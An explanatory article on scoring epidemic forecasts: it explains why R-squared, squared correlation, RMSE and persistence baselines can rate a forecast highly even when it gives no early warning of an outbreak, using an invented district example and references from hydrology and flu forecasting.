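# Evaluating epidemic forecasts: R-squared, sensitivity and other metrics, and what each hides about outbreak detection

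## Forecasting case counts and flagging outbreaks

Epidemic forecasting predicts how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths from an infectious disease will appear in official reports over the coming weeks. Hospitals and health departments use these forecasts to plan beds, staff and supplies. Outbreak detection uses the same reports for a narrower purpose, which is to notice when a disease has begun to spread beyond its usual level and raise an alarm.

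Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, trace mathematical epidemic forecasting to 1971, when Baroyan and colleagues predicted the course of an influenza epidemic in the main cities of the Soviet Union. Much forecasting is now done in shared exercises. The best known is FluSight, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. Dozens of outside teams submit influenza forecasts to it every week of the season. At the start of December 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 53 of these forecasts from 43 groups and predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 US flu hospital admissions for the week ending December 19.

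That range is wide, and CDC cautions that the combined forecast, though among the most accurate in past seasons, may not reliably predict rapid changes. Yet CDC (2026) says elsewhere that the purpose of flu forecasting is to help predict when admissions may change. So a forecast can have a good record and still be weak at predicting the changes people most want to know about. Whether people notice this weakness depends on how they score the forecast.

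### What a surveillance count measures

A surveillance count is the number of events of a defined kind reported to a surveillance system in a given period. The flu forecasts above predict one such count, the number of laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions that US hospitals must report each week to a national database.

Case counts miss some infections because an infected person is counted only after seeking care, getting a diagnosis and having a clinic or laboratory report the result, and people drop out at every step. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* distinguishes under-ascertainment, in which infected people never seek care because they have mild symptoms or none, from underreporting, in which people seek care but the system fails to record their illness.

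Case counts can miss most infections. In Tompkins County, New York, positive laboratory tests implied that 16.6% of residents had ever caught COVID-19 by February 2022. Cazer, Lawless and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infection and immunity in a New York county*, tested for antibodies in randomly chosen households in one city of that county and estimated that 49% had. Their sample was only 105 people, so the ratio is imprecise, but two later rounds in neighbouring towns each gave 45%, against county figures of 19.1% and 23.8%. The gap was wider in Tombouctou, Mali, where officials had recorded 532 cases, under 1% of the population, when Thera, Cissoko and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution and determinants of COVID-19 seroprevalence in a hard-to-access health district*, found antibodies in 309 of 923 people tested, about a third.

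Forecasters nonetheless predict reported cases rather than infections, because they can later check their forecasts against the reported count. They must therefore also predict how cases will be reported. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, note that counts can fall over holidays and rise at the end of a season, when staff prepare final reports, without transmission falling or rising. Held and Meyer included a separate term for Christmas week in most of their models of Swiss influenza.

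Reporting delays between clinic and ministry also distort the most recent weeks' figures, which are nearly always too low and rise as late reports come in. Suppose 80 people fell ill two weeks ago and 100 fell ill last week, and that reports have arrived for 90% of the earlier group but only 60% of the later one. The reported counts would fall from 72 to 60, even though the number of new cases rose by a quarter.

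Reporting delays vary widely between systems. For dengue haemorrhagic fever in Thailand, it took ten weeks for 75% of cases to reach the health ministry, so Lauer and colleagues discarded the latest twelve weeks of data before forecasting. Modern electronic reporting is much faster but still incomplete. When CDC issued its December 2026 forecast, 33 states had full data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the latest week.

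### Nowcasting, forecasting and detection

Forecasters often have to estimate the recent past before they can predict the future, because the recent past is also uncertain. A nowcast is an estimate of the current state of an epidemic that corrects for reports still to come. A forecast is a quantitative prediction of what has yet to happen. Lauer and colleagues treat the nowcast as a special case of the forecast, since both concern numbers not yet observed. For example, an estimate for April 15 made on May 1 from data that end on April 1 is still a prediction, even though April 15 has passed.

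A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the week it refers to. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes how FluSight numbered its horizons in the 2023–24 season. Teams submitted on a Wednesday, and horizon 0 was the week ending the following Saturday. Horizon −1 was the week already over, and the furthest was horizon 3. A team that did well at horizon −1 had shown it could fill in late reports, which is useful but is not early warning.

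Unlike forecasting, outbreak detection involves estimating the normal range of counts for the time of year and looking for a week that falls outside it. *Game Over for the Baseline* gives a retrospective example. Researchers fitted Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, to 300 weeks of pre-pandemic US influenza hospitalisation rates and projected those rates forward as if nothing had changed. The observed rate first exceeded the projection's 95% interval in early February 2020. When they refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different season each time, nine of the refits gave the same date.

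A large error is a failure in forecasting, but this style of outbreak detection uses it as the signal. That is one reason the two traditions developed different measures of success.

Forecasters can also use predicted case counts to warn of an outbreak before the cases arrive, by comparing the predictions with a threshold at or above which a week counts as an outbreak week. Agencies usually derive such thresholds from past data, and some add conditions. For the 2015–16 season, CDC's *Forecast Targets* counted the flu season as started only if the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness stayed at or above a baseline for three consecutive weeks.

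### Distance and uncertainty

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports that accuracy generally falls quickly beyond about a month. Small errors grow because transmission compounds, and people change their behaviour in the meantime.

A claim that a model is accurate means very little unless it states how far ahead the model forecasts. Held and Meyer tested forecasts of weekly counts of flu-like illness in Switzerland, using the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, in cases. One week ahead, their best statistical model had an error of 1,769, compared with 5,010 for a naive forecast built from the same calendar week in earlier years. When they forecast whole seasons, thirty weeks ahead from early December, the model's error rose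 to 8,749, which was worse than the naive forecast's 6,527.

A point forecast is a single number, while a probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. Lauer and colleagues give the example of dengue in Singapore, where a point forecast for some week might be 25 cases. A probabilistic forecast might also show that 25 is the most likely count but has only a 10% chance of being exactly right. The difference matters most when an outbreak could either die out or grow very large. The average of those two outcomes is a medium-sized outbreak that hardly anyone expects, and a planner who sees only the average will prepare for an outbreak of the wrong size.

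Most shared forecasting exercises collect something between a single number and a full distribution. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* analyses records from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted a median and eleven prediction intervals for each target. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the observed value, so about 95 in every 100 observations should fall inside a forecaster's 95% intervals.

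### Fair tests and the persistence forecast

A modeller can always make a model match past data more closely by adding variables. The error on the data used for fitting, called the in-sample error, is a poor guide to future performance because a flexible model fits chance variations in particular years as well as patterns that repeat. Out-of-sample error, measured on data not used for fitting, is the right measure of forecast accuracy.

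Lauer and colleagues show clearly that the choice of best model can depend on how the models are tested. They tried 202 models for predicting yearly dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces, using data from 2000 to 2009. The model with the smallest in-sample error used 14 explanatory variables. When they predicted each year from a fit to the other nine, a model with 5 variables did best. Finally, they ran the test that matters, predicting each year in 2010 to 2014 using the years before it, and a model with one variable did best.

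Real-time testing copies that last step. The forecaster starts at a given date, uses only the data available then, records a prediction, moves forward and repeats. The data must exclude late reports that have since been added to the counts. Even a strict test will count a forecast as wrong if it prompts measures that prevent the predicted epidemic, a problem Lauer and colleagues call the feedback loop.

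Out-of-sample error still needs a baseline for comparison. An average miss of 50 cases may be good in a country that reports 5,000 a week and poor in a town that reports 60. The usual baseline is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If this week had 200 cases, the forecast is 200 for next week and for the week after. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* describes a baseline of this type, used by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its median was the latest week's reported deaths, and its uncertainty was based on the size of past weekly changes. FluSight has used the same design.

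A forecast of no change is nearly right most of the time, because weekly counts seldom move far in seven days, so it is a baseline worth beating. But it can never predict a turn, because its median is flat at every horizon, whether the epidemic is dormant or doubling.

Whether a model beats the baseline also depends on which baseline it is. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten baselines on past forecasts from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs, and the share of influenza models that did better than the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the one chosen. I would still use baselines, but I would ask which one a model was compared with.

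### How many, which way, and whether to act

People use the same forecast to answer different questions. A hospital manager ordering supplies wants to know how many admissions to expect. For this purpose, forecasters evaluate a forecast by its average error in cases, or by R-squared, which compares the squared errors with the natural variation of the series. If the forecast includes prediction intervals, they use the weighted interval score (WIS) and coverage. WIS is a penalty that grows with the width of the intervals and with how far observations fall outside them, and coverage is the share of observations that fall inside.

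Other forecast users may care less about the number than about whether the epidemic is growing. Kerr and colleagues describe a separate FluSight task in which teams spread probability over five categories, from large decrease to large increase. Weeks with very low counts are labeled "stable", because a move from 3 admissions to 5 is probably noise. The natural measures are the share of weeks in which the forecast category was correct, or a score for the probabilities themselves.

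Then there is the official who must decide whether to open a ward or warn the public, and for whom the forecast comes down to yes or no. Four alarm measures apply:

- Sensitivity is the share of true outbreak weeks, or of whole outbreaks, that the forecaster flagged.
- Specificity is the share of non-outbreak weeks that the forecaster left alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that a real outbreak followed.
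- Lead time is the gap between the alarm and the onset, the first week of the outbreak.

A forecast can be close to the actual case count and still fail to flag an outbreak. If the alarm threshold is 100 cases and a week brings 102, a forecast of 98 is off by only 4 but doesn't raise the alarm, while a forecast of 180 is off by 78 but does. NFIDD's *Forecast evaluation*, a session from a course on infectious disease modelling, recommends combining several metrics and choosing them based on what the forecast is for.

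### A small outbreak, forecast twice

An invented district reports case counts for sixteen weeks, following a week with 10 cases. An outbreak week is one with 40 or more cases, and the outbreak runs from week 5 through week 11. Forecasts A and B are each made one week ahead for every week. Forecast A is the persistence forecast, and Forecast B comes from a model whose details do not matter here. To keep the arithmetic simple, both are point forecasts and the counts are final.

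| Week | Observed cases | Forecast A | Forecast B | Outbreak week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 30 | no |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 60 | yes (onset) |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 90 | yes |
| 7 | 70 | 60 | 100 | yes |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 100 | yes |
| 9 | 60 | 70 | 60 | yes |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | yes |
| 11 | 40 | 50 | 40 | yes |
| 12 | 30 | 40 | 30 | no |
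| 13 | 20 | 30 | 20 | no |
| 14 | 10 | 20 | 10 | no |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |

Judging by eye from a chart, most people would choose Forecast A over Forecast B. Forecast A has the same shape as the data and the same peak of 70, but one week late, and it never misses by more than 20 cases. Forecast B climbs to 100 when the district never reports more than 70, and it is 30 cases too high for three weeks in a row.

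## How R-squared is computed and what it measures

R-squared turns that judgement by eye into a number. It compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who, every week, predicts the average of the counts that officials eventually report. The sixteen counts in the invented district add up to 520, so the rival predicts 32.5 cases every week. No real forecaster could do this, because nobody knows the average until the season is over.

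To work out R-squared, take the rival's error in each week, square it and add up the squares. In week 1 the rival is 22.5 cases too high, which adds 506.25. In week 7 the rival is 37.5 too low, which adds 1,406.25. Over the sixteen weeks the squares come to 8,100, which statisticians call the total sum of squares. Then do the same for the actual forecast. Forecast A misses by 10 cases in eight weeks and by 20 in two, so its squared errors come to 1,600. Forecast B misses by 10 in two weeks, by 20 in one and by 30 in three, which makes 3,300. The formula is:

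R-squared = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (total sum of squares)

Forecast A has an R-squared of 1 − 1,600/8,100 = 0.80, and Forecast B has an R-squared of 1 − 3,300/8,100 = 0.59. The sum of A's squared errors is about a fifth of what it would be if the forecast were always the observed mean, and the sum of B's is about two fifths.

The common reading of an R-squared of 0.80, "the model explains 80% of the variation", works for a textbook regression but badly for a forecast, because a forecast's R-squared can be negative. When an analyst fits a straight line with an intercept by least squares, R-squared can't fall below zero, because the flat line at the mean is one of the possible lines and the best line can't do worse than it. An out-of-sample forecast can do worse than the mean, and its R-squared has no lower limit. For example, if someone predicts 20 cases every week because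 that was last year's average, the squared errors sum to 10,600 and R-squared is −0.31.

### The same number in hydrology

Hydrologists have used this formula since 1970, when Nash and Sutcliffe proposed it for judging models of river flow. They call it the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) defines NSE as the R-squared between simulated and observed flow, and counts the river sites where a model scores below zero, meaning that it predicts flow worse than the site's average would. *HydroTuring* (2026) lists NSE as one of the field's two standard scores.

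The hydrologists' experience is useful here because a river record resembles an epidemic curve, with long low stretches and a few surges that matter far more than the rest. Hydrologists have also argued about this measure for decades, and epidemic forecasters have used it under yet another name. In *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) define a "normalized mean squared error" as the average squared error divided by the variance of the observations. This equals one minus R-squared, apart from a trivial difference in how they compute the variance. They left it out of the six measures they chose for comparing flu forecasts.

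### Errors in cases: RMSE and MAE

Two simpler measures, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), don't compare the forecast with a baseline. The MAE is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction. Held and Meyer used the RMSE to judge their forecasts of Swiss influenza. Both measures are expressed as a number of cases.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
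| Sum of squared errors | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| RMSE | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| MAE | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| R-squared | 0.80 | 0.59 |

On a single test period, R-squared and RMSE always rank forecasts in the same order, because the total sum of squares is the same for every forecast. MAE can rank them differently. Here it gives the same order, but the two forecasts are nearly level on absolute error because Forecast B is exactly right in ten weeks and Forecast A in only six. Squaring widens the gap, since a miss of 30 counts nine times as much as a miss of 10. The order did change when Tabataba and colleagues compared six configurations of one model on the peak of the 2013–14 flu season in a US region. Method 3 beat Method 6 by MAE (3,263 against 3,311), but Method 6 beat Method 3 by RMSE (4,949 against 5,147).

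Because errors are squared, a few weeks can largely determine R-squared. The three weeks around the peak account for 2,700 of Forecast B's total squared error of 3,300. Had B overshot by 10 in those weeks instead of 30, its R-squared would have been 0.89, well above A's. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* (2021) argues more generally that a few data points can dominate the sum, so the score from one record is a rather uncertain estimate of how the model would do on another. This applies to forecasts scored on a single epidemic season, which is a very short record.

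### Squared correlation is something else

Many papers that report an "R-squared" have computed the squared correlation between forecasts and observations. This measures how closely the points on a plot of forecasts against observations fall along any sloping straight line, not just the line where the two are equal. Forecasts that are always double the observed values would therefore get a perfect score of 1.

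If a forecaster predicts ten times the true count every week, so that a week with 70 cases gets a forecast of 700, the squared correlation is 1 but R-squared is −249. If the forecaster instead predicts 80 minus the true count, the forecast falls as the epidemic grows and rises as it fades. The correlation is then −1, so the squared correlation is again 1, but R-squared is −3.4.

Forecasts A and B are more realistic, but the two measures still rank them differently. A has the higher R-squared, while B has the higher squared correlation (0.91 versus 0.81).

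*Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) gives an identity, from earlier work by Murphy, in which R-squared equals the squared correlation between forecasts and observations minus two penalties. The scale penalty is the squared difference between the correlation and the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to the observations'. The bias penalty is the squared difference between the average forecast and the average observation, divided by the observations' variance.

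| | Squared correlation | Scale penalty | Bias penalty | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.812 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Forecast B | 0.910 | 0.224 | 0.093 | 0.593 |

Forecast A is the observed series shifted one week late. Both series start and end at 10, so A has exactly the right average and spread and incurs almost no penalty for them. Forecast B averages 39.4 cases against the true 32.5, and its spread is 1.43 times that of the observed series.

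The penalties can only lower R-squared, so it can never exceed the squared correlation. The squared correlation is the R-squared that Forecast B would reach after the best possible straight-line correction, which here means multiplying each forecast by 0.67 and adding 6. This would lower the forecast peak from 100 to 73. But nobody could have worked out those two figures before the season ended, so the squared correlation of 0.91 partly reflects hindsight. If a model overshoots in the same way every season, a forecaster can learn the correction from earlier seasons, and a high squared correlation with a low R-squared suggests that this is worth trying.

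Gupta and colleagues also conclude from the algebra that, for a given correlation, R-squared is highest when the forecasts vary less than the observations do. Forecast A has the right spread, yet pulling every forecast a tenth of the way towards 32.5 would raise its R-squared from 0.802 to 0.812 while lowering the peak from 70 to 66. The gain is tiny here because the correlation is already high, but it is larger with weaker models. Hydrologists who tune a model to maximise this score tend to end up with one that understates floods, whereas someone planning hospital beds would, if anything, prefer a forecast that overstates the peak.

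Inconsistent naming makes all this hard to detect in published work. Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, uses "coefficient of determination" for the squared correlation, and warns that it can be high even when the model's average is far off. Other authors use the same phrase for R-squared. Tabataba and colleagues point to three influenza forecasting studies that measured accuracy by correlation coefficients. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to the kvr2 software package, recounts that Tarald Kvålseth's "Cautionary Note about R²" classified eight existing formulas in 1985. They agree for linear regression with an intercept but can differ widely otherwise. One of the eight divides the spread of the forecasts around the observed mean by the total sum of squares. It gives Forecast A a perfect 1.00 and Forecast B 2.13, as though B explained 213% of the variation. An R-squared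 of 0.91 reported for an epidemic forecast is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

### Quiet years and severe years

Even with the formula settled, the value depends on the season as well as on the forecaster. Dividing both sums by the number of weeks gives another way to write it:

R-squared = 1 − RMSE² / (variance of the observed counts)

With the RMSE fixed at 10 cases, R-squared still changes with the size of the season. In the worked example, the variance is 506 and R-squared is 0.80. Halving every count gives a quiet year that peaks at 35, below the outbreak threshold of 40. The variance falls to a quarter, and R-squared falls to 0.21. Doubling every count gives a severe year that peaks at 140, and R-squared rises to 0.95.

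Some of that difference is fair, since the same error is worse in a small outbreak than in a large one. If the errors had halved along with the counts, R-squared would have stayed at 0.80. The main attraction of R-squared is that it doesn't depend on scale in this way. But it is misleading to take the 0.95 as evidence that the forecaster had improved, or to compare the R-squared of a model tested in a bad winter with that of one tested in a mild winter.

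In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) split one river record into two parts, on which a model scored 0.77 and 0.75. On the whole record, the same simulations scored 0.80, higher than on either part. In a dry river basin, a model scored above 0.7 over the full test period but below zero in four of the individual years. The river barely varied within some of those years, so the yearly average, which the model is scored against, was an extremely good predictor. Average squared error for a whole record, by contrast, always lies between the figures for its parts.

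Forecast A has the same property in an extreme form. Its R-squared is −0.24 over the seven outbreak weeks and 0.05 over the nine other weeks, so it doesn't do much better than a flat line in either period. Over the whole season, its R-squared is 0.80. Most of that 0.80 reflects the large gap between outbreak weeks and quiet weeks, which almost any forecast that tracks recent counts can follow but a flat line can't. R-squared also rises for related reasons when counts are very similar from week to week or when large and small districts are pooled.

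Teams that forecast for many places often compute R-squared for each place and report the mean, which gives more weight to places where little happened. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) writes one minus R-squared as squared error times a weight, where the weight is one over the total sum of squares for that place. A total squared error of 1,600 lowers R-squared by 0.20 in the original district and by 0.79 in the half-sized one. A team that trains its model on this average will therefore mostly fit places with flat curves, which is a poor priority for anyone interested in outbreaks.

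### Choosing a better rival

Seasonal effects on the score come largely from its baseline, the mean of the observations, which is easy to beat in some settings and hard to beat in others. For this reason, Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, regard a score of zero as a low bar, and one that is lower for some rivers than for others. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, show that in high mountain catchments, where snowmelt produces the same rise and fall each year, predicting the average flow for each calendar day can score 0.85 without a model of the river. Their own model scored 0.92 on the Lonza and 0.90 on the Drance, two Swiss rivers. The calendar-day averages scored 0.72 and 0.84, so the model added a lot on the Lonza but rather little on the Drance.

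R-squared can be adapted to compare a model with a sensible benchmark instead of the mean, by replacing the squared deviations from the mean in the denominator with the benchmark's squared errors. For the Leaf River in Mississippi, a model scored 0.87 in both 1948 and 1978 by the ordinary formula. Against a benchmark that simply scaled, delayed and smoothed the rainfall, the same simulations scored 0.72 in 1948 and 0.56 in 1978, because the benchmark did much better in the later year.

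For weekly case counts, the obvious benchmark is the persistence forecast, which is Forecast A. Against it, Forecast A scores zero by definition and Forecast B scores 1 − 3,300/1,600 = −1.06. This is much lower than B's earlier score of 0.59, and arguably a better measure if only the size of the errors matters. Forecast A's earlier score of 0.80 came from a method that uses no information about the future beyond last week's number.

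### Should R-squared be the standard measure?

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) are the strongest advocates of R-squared. In *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, they recommend it as the standard way to evaluate regression in any scientific field. Their main argument is that R-squared can be interpreted on its own, whereas an RMSE of 0.7 could belong to an excellent model or a useless one, depending on the units. R-squared can be compared between a study that measures depression on a scale of 0 to 10 and one that uses a scale of 0 to 100.

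The same paper also gives an example relevant to outbreak forecasting. The observed values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, and the forecaster predicts 1 every time. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the observation. Rescaled to run from zero (worst) to one (best), it is 0.88, while R-squared is −0.35. The forecaster was right five times out of seven but missed the rise at the end, a failure that shows up in R-squared here but not in the percentage error.

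Chicco and colleagues' other evidence for R-squared is less convincing. They compared three machine-learning methods by six measures on records of 615 people, most of them healthy and the rest with hepatitis C. Random forests ranked first and decision trees last by R-squared, but decision trees ranked first by SMAPE. They argue in R-squared's favour that three of the six measures gave its ranking. But those three were R-squared itself, mean squared error and RMSE, which, as they show, must rank models identically on the same data, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. On a second dataset, about obesity, MAE and the ordinary percentage error also agreed with R-squared, which is better support.

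Chicco and colleagues' claim that an R-squared of 0.8 indicates very good performance whatever the distribution of the data fails for epidemics. A forecast based on the calendar reached 0.85 in the mountains, and the persistence forecast reaches 0.80 in the worked example. Chicco and colleagues tested their methods on patients randomly assigned to training and test groups, where there is no previous week's value to copy. The average is a reasonable baseline for data like that, but a poor one for a series in which each value resembles the one before.

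Hydrologists who know these problems well mostly still defend the measure. Koutsoyiannis calls it the best available, but says it can fail when the data are far from a bell-shaped distribution, as epidemic counts usually are. Klotz and colleagues keep it as a well-established tool and ask for a range of measures beside it. Others would drop it, including Williams, who argued in 2025 that hydrologists should report RMSE and MAE instead because such scores mix a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) reply in *Comment on Williams (2025)* that error measures have the same flaw, since errors depend on how variable the flow is, and that a shared score helps people compare models on standard tests.

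Clark and colleagues seem to be right about the flaw, and it also applies to epidemics. If a forecaster is wrong by 15% every week, RMSE will be small in a mild winter and large in a severe one, but R-squared will be the same in both if the two curves have the same shape. If a forecaster is wrong by 10 cases every week, RMSE will be the same in both winters, but R-squared will be lower in the mild one. Reporting RMSE together with R-squared and the variance of the counts takes almost no effort and lets readers check any one of the three against the other two. This check would also reveal whether the "R-squared" was really a squared correlation.

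## When a high R-squared misleads about early warning

A forecast can have an R-squared of 0.90 and give no warning of an outbreak, even when the published figure is a true R-squared and not a squared correlation. Six conditions make this likely, and anyone with the weekly counts can check for each using simple arithmetic. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches between 2008 and 2015, met several of them at once.

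### Copying last week's count

Case counts usually change slowly from one week to the next. Statisticians measure this with autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own past values. The lag-one autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each week's count and the previous week's.

This number determines how well the persistence forecast scores. Suppose a series is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay the same over time, and call the variance V. The average squared difference between one week and the next is V + V − 2rV, or 2V(1 − r). That is also the average squared error of the persistence forecast. Dividing by V and subtracting from one gives:

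R-squared of the persistence forecast = 1 − 2(1 − r) = 2r − 1

When r is 0.95, the persistence forecast has an R-squared of 0.90. In the worked example r is 0.90, and the formula gives 0.80, which matches Forecast A's score. The formula requires only that the forecasts and the observations have the same mean and variance. This is nearly true of any record that starts and ends at a low level, even though epidemics are not really stationary.

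But the persistence forecast never predicts a rise before it happens. Forecast A first reaches 40 cases in week 6, a week after the onset. A persistence forecast made two weeks ahead would be two weeks late, and reporting delays would make it even later.

A model that takes recent counts as inputs can end up very close to the persistence forecast, because repeating last week's number is an easy way to keep squared errors small. Comparing the forecasts with counts from the week before the target week can reveal this. Forecast A has a correlation of 0.90 with the target week and 1.00 with the week before. Forecast B's correlations are 0.95 and 0.75, so it does more than repeat the previous week's count.

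Goncalves and Rouco (2026), in *Chaotic and Stochastic Components in an Influenza Surveillance Series*, predicted the weekly share of flu tests that came back positive across the Northern Hemisphere. Their best R-squared was 0.92 one week ahead and fell to 0.73 at five weeks. They also found the series strongly persistent. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, would score 0.92 if the correlation between consecutive weeks were 0.96, which is quite possible for an average over half the world. For US flu, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, found that estimates from a model using only CDC's past figures, the latest a week old, had a correlation of 0.97 with the current figures. So the 0.92 could come from a very good model or mostly from a slow-moving series. Scoring the persistence forecast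 on the same weeks would help show which.

### Missing the onset

Suppose a forecast is perfect in every week of the worked example except weeks 4 and 5, when it stays at 10 cases. It misses by 10 and 30 cases, so the squared errors sum to 1,000 and R-squared is 0.88. That is higher than Forecast A's 0.80 and Forecast B's 0.59, although only B reaches the outbreak threshold in week 5.

The onset contributes little to the total sum of squares because the count is close to the season's average as it rises. Weeks 4 and 5 account for only 212.5 of the total of 8,100, or 2.6%, and the rest comes mainly from the peak and the quiet weeks. With more quiet weeks in the record, a missed onset lowers R-squared even less. If the record covered a full year, with 36 more weeks of 10 cases that the forecaster predicted correctly, the same miss would leave an R-squared of 0.93.

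Persistence has a larger total squared error over the season (1,600) than this forecast, so comparing their totals doesn't reveal the problem. In weeks 4 and 5, however, persistence has a squared error of 500, half that of the forecast. Evaluating early warning therefore requires scoring the weeks around each onset separately.

Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, similarly tested eleven forecasting methods on 10,799 past outbreaks of 13 diseases, scoring them separately before and after each peak. A family of fairly simple neural networks was the most reliable overall, but older statistical methods did slightly better before the peak.

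### Seasons that follow the calendar

A forecaster can also do well by predicting the average of past years for each calendar week. The R-squared of this forecast is the share of the total variance that comes from the seasonal pattern rather than from differences between years. That share is large when a disease returns at about the same time every year, so the forecast can score highly without any information about the current year, as Schaefli and Gupta found with snow-fed rivers. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* notes that forecasts built from past case counts have been a competitive benchmark for West Nile virus.

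Suppose the invented district has the same sixteen-week curve nine years in a row, and the forecaster predicts that curve in all ten years. In the tenth year the outbreak arrives three weeks early. R-squared is 0.86 over the ten years but −0.41 for the tenth year, which contains all of the error. That year, the forecast doesn't reach 40 cases until three weeks after the onset.

Scoring each season separately reveals this, and the most unusual season deserves the most attention, because health departments already know that flu comes in winter. Unusual seasons also seem to be harder to predict. AMJ's *Which Disease Seasons Are Hardest to Forecast?* summarises a 2026 analysis by White and colleagues, who measured how regular the pattern of California flu hospital admissions was in each season. Seasons with high peaks were generally more regular and so more forecastable, but those spanning the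 2009 flu pandemic were less forecastable than their size would suggest.

### Large and small districts together

Researchers who forecast for many places sometimes put all the places and weeks into a single R-squared. The variance of the pooled counts then has two parts: the variance between the districts' averages, and the variance within districts from week to week. If the forecaster predicts each district's own average every week, the squared error is exactly the second part, so:

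R-squared = between-district variance / (between-district variance + within-district variance)

A forecast that predicts each district's average every week gets an R-squared of 0.8 whenever the variance between districts is four times the variance within them. Suppose a second district always reports 90 more cases than the first, with 100 in quiet weeks and 160 at the peak. The districts average 32.5 and 122.5 cases, so the variance is 2,025 between districts and 506 within each. Predicting 32.5 cases for one district and 122.5 for the other every week therefore gives an R-squared of 0.80. Forecast A got the same score in the first district, but it did follow the epidemic, a week late.

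Scoring each district separately gives these flat forecasts an R-squared of exactly zero. Using cases per 100,000 people instead of counts removes the effect of population size, but districts can still differ in how many people get tested or in how common the disease usually is.

### Running totals and moving averages

In a new outbreak, officials often publish the total number of cases so far. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* notes that most modellers of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, especially the early ones, fitted their models to national running totals. A running total is easy to predict, because most of next week's total is already known.

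Suppose a forecaster in the worked example predicts each week's cumulative case count by adding Forecast A's number to the last known count. The errors are the same, so their squares still sum to 1,600, but the total sum of squares rises from 8,100 to 596,375. R-squared therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.997. Forecast B gets 0.994 by the same method, and a forecast of no new cases every week gets 0.96.

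Fitting models to running totals also makes modellers overconfident. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, with a known reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible). They then fitted a simpler model, with no randomness in transmission, to the weekly counts and to the running totals. Both fits recovered the reproduction number fairly accurately on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

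The modellers fitted the model to running totals with a method that assumes each week's reporting error is independent, but an overcount in week 3 stays in the total for every later week. The totals are also much smoother than the weekly counts, so the model appeared to fit them very well and the modellers greatly underestimated the noise.

King and colleagues recommend always fitting the raw counts. They also recommend comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. When they did this with weekly Ebola counts, the lag-one autocorrelation in Guinea and Liberia was higher than in nearly all of their 500 simulations, so they advised scepticism about forecasts from that model.

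Moving averages cause a milder version of the same problem. Today's seven-day average shares six of its days with yesterday's. If the daily counts are pure noise, the lag-one autocorrelation of the averages is 6/7, and the persistence formula gives an R-squared of 2 × 6/7 − 1 = 0.71 for predicting tomorrow's average, even though the daily counts are unpredictable. Forecasting at least seven days ahead removes this advantage because the two averages then share no days.

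### Borrowed information and missing extremes

An in-sample R-squared can be high even if the inputs are useless. If an analyst fits n weeks of noise using p unrelated inputs, the expected in-sample R-squared is p/(n − 1). With ten inputs and sixteen weeks, this is 0.67. It is higher if the analyst picks the ten best inputs from a large collection.

Information about the test weeks can also leak into a forecast that seems to be out of sample. This can happen when weeks are assigned at random to fitting and testing, because most test weeks then lie between two weeks used for fitting. In the worked example, forecasting each week as the average of the weeks before and after it gives an R-squared of 0.98. It also puts week 5 at exactly 40 cases, which looks like perfect early warning but relies on the count for week 6. Real-time testing prevents this leak.

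A centred moving average has the same flaw, since it includes days that have not yet happened. In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of data sources meant to give early notice of an epidemic, such as web searches and wastewater. They recommend smoothing only with data available at the time, and warn that analysts who use finalised counts will tend to overstate how useful a source would have been.

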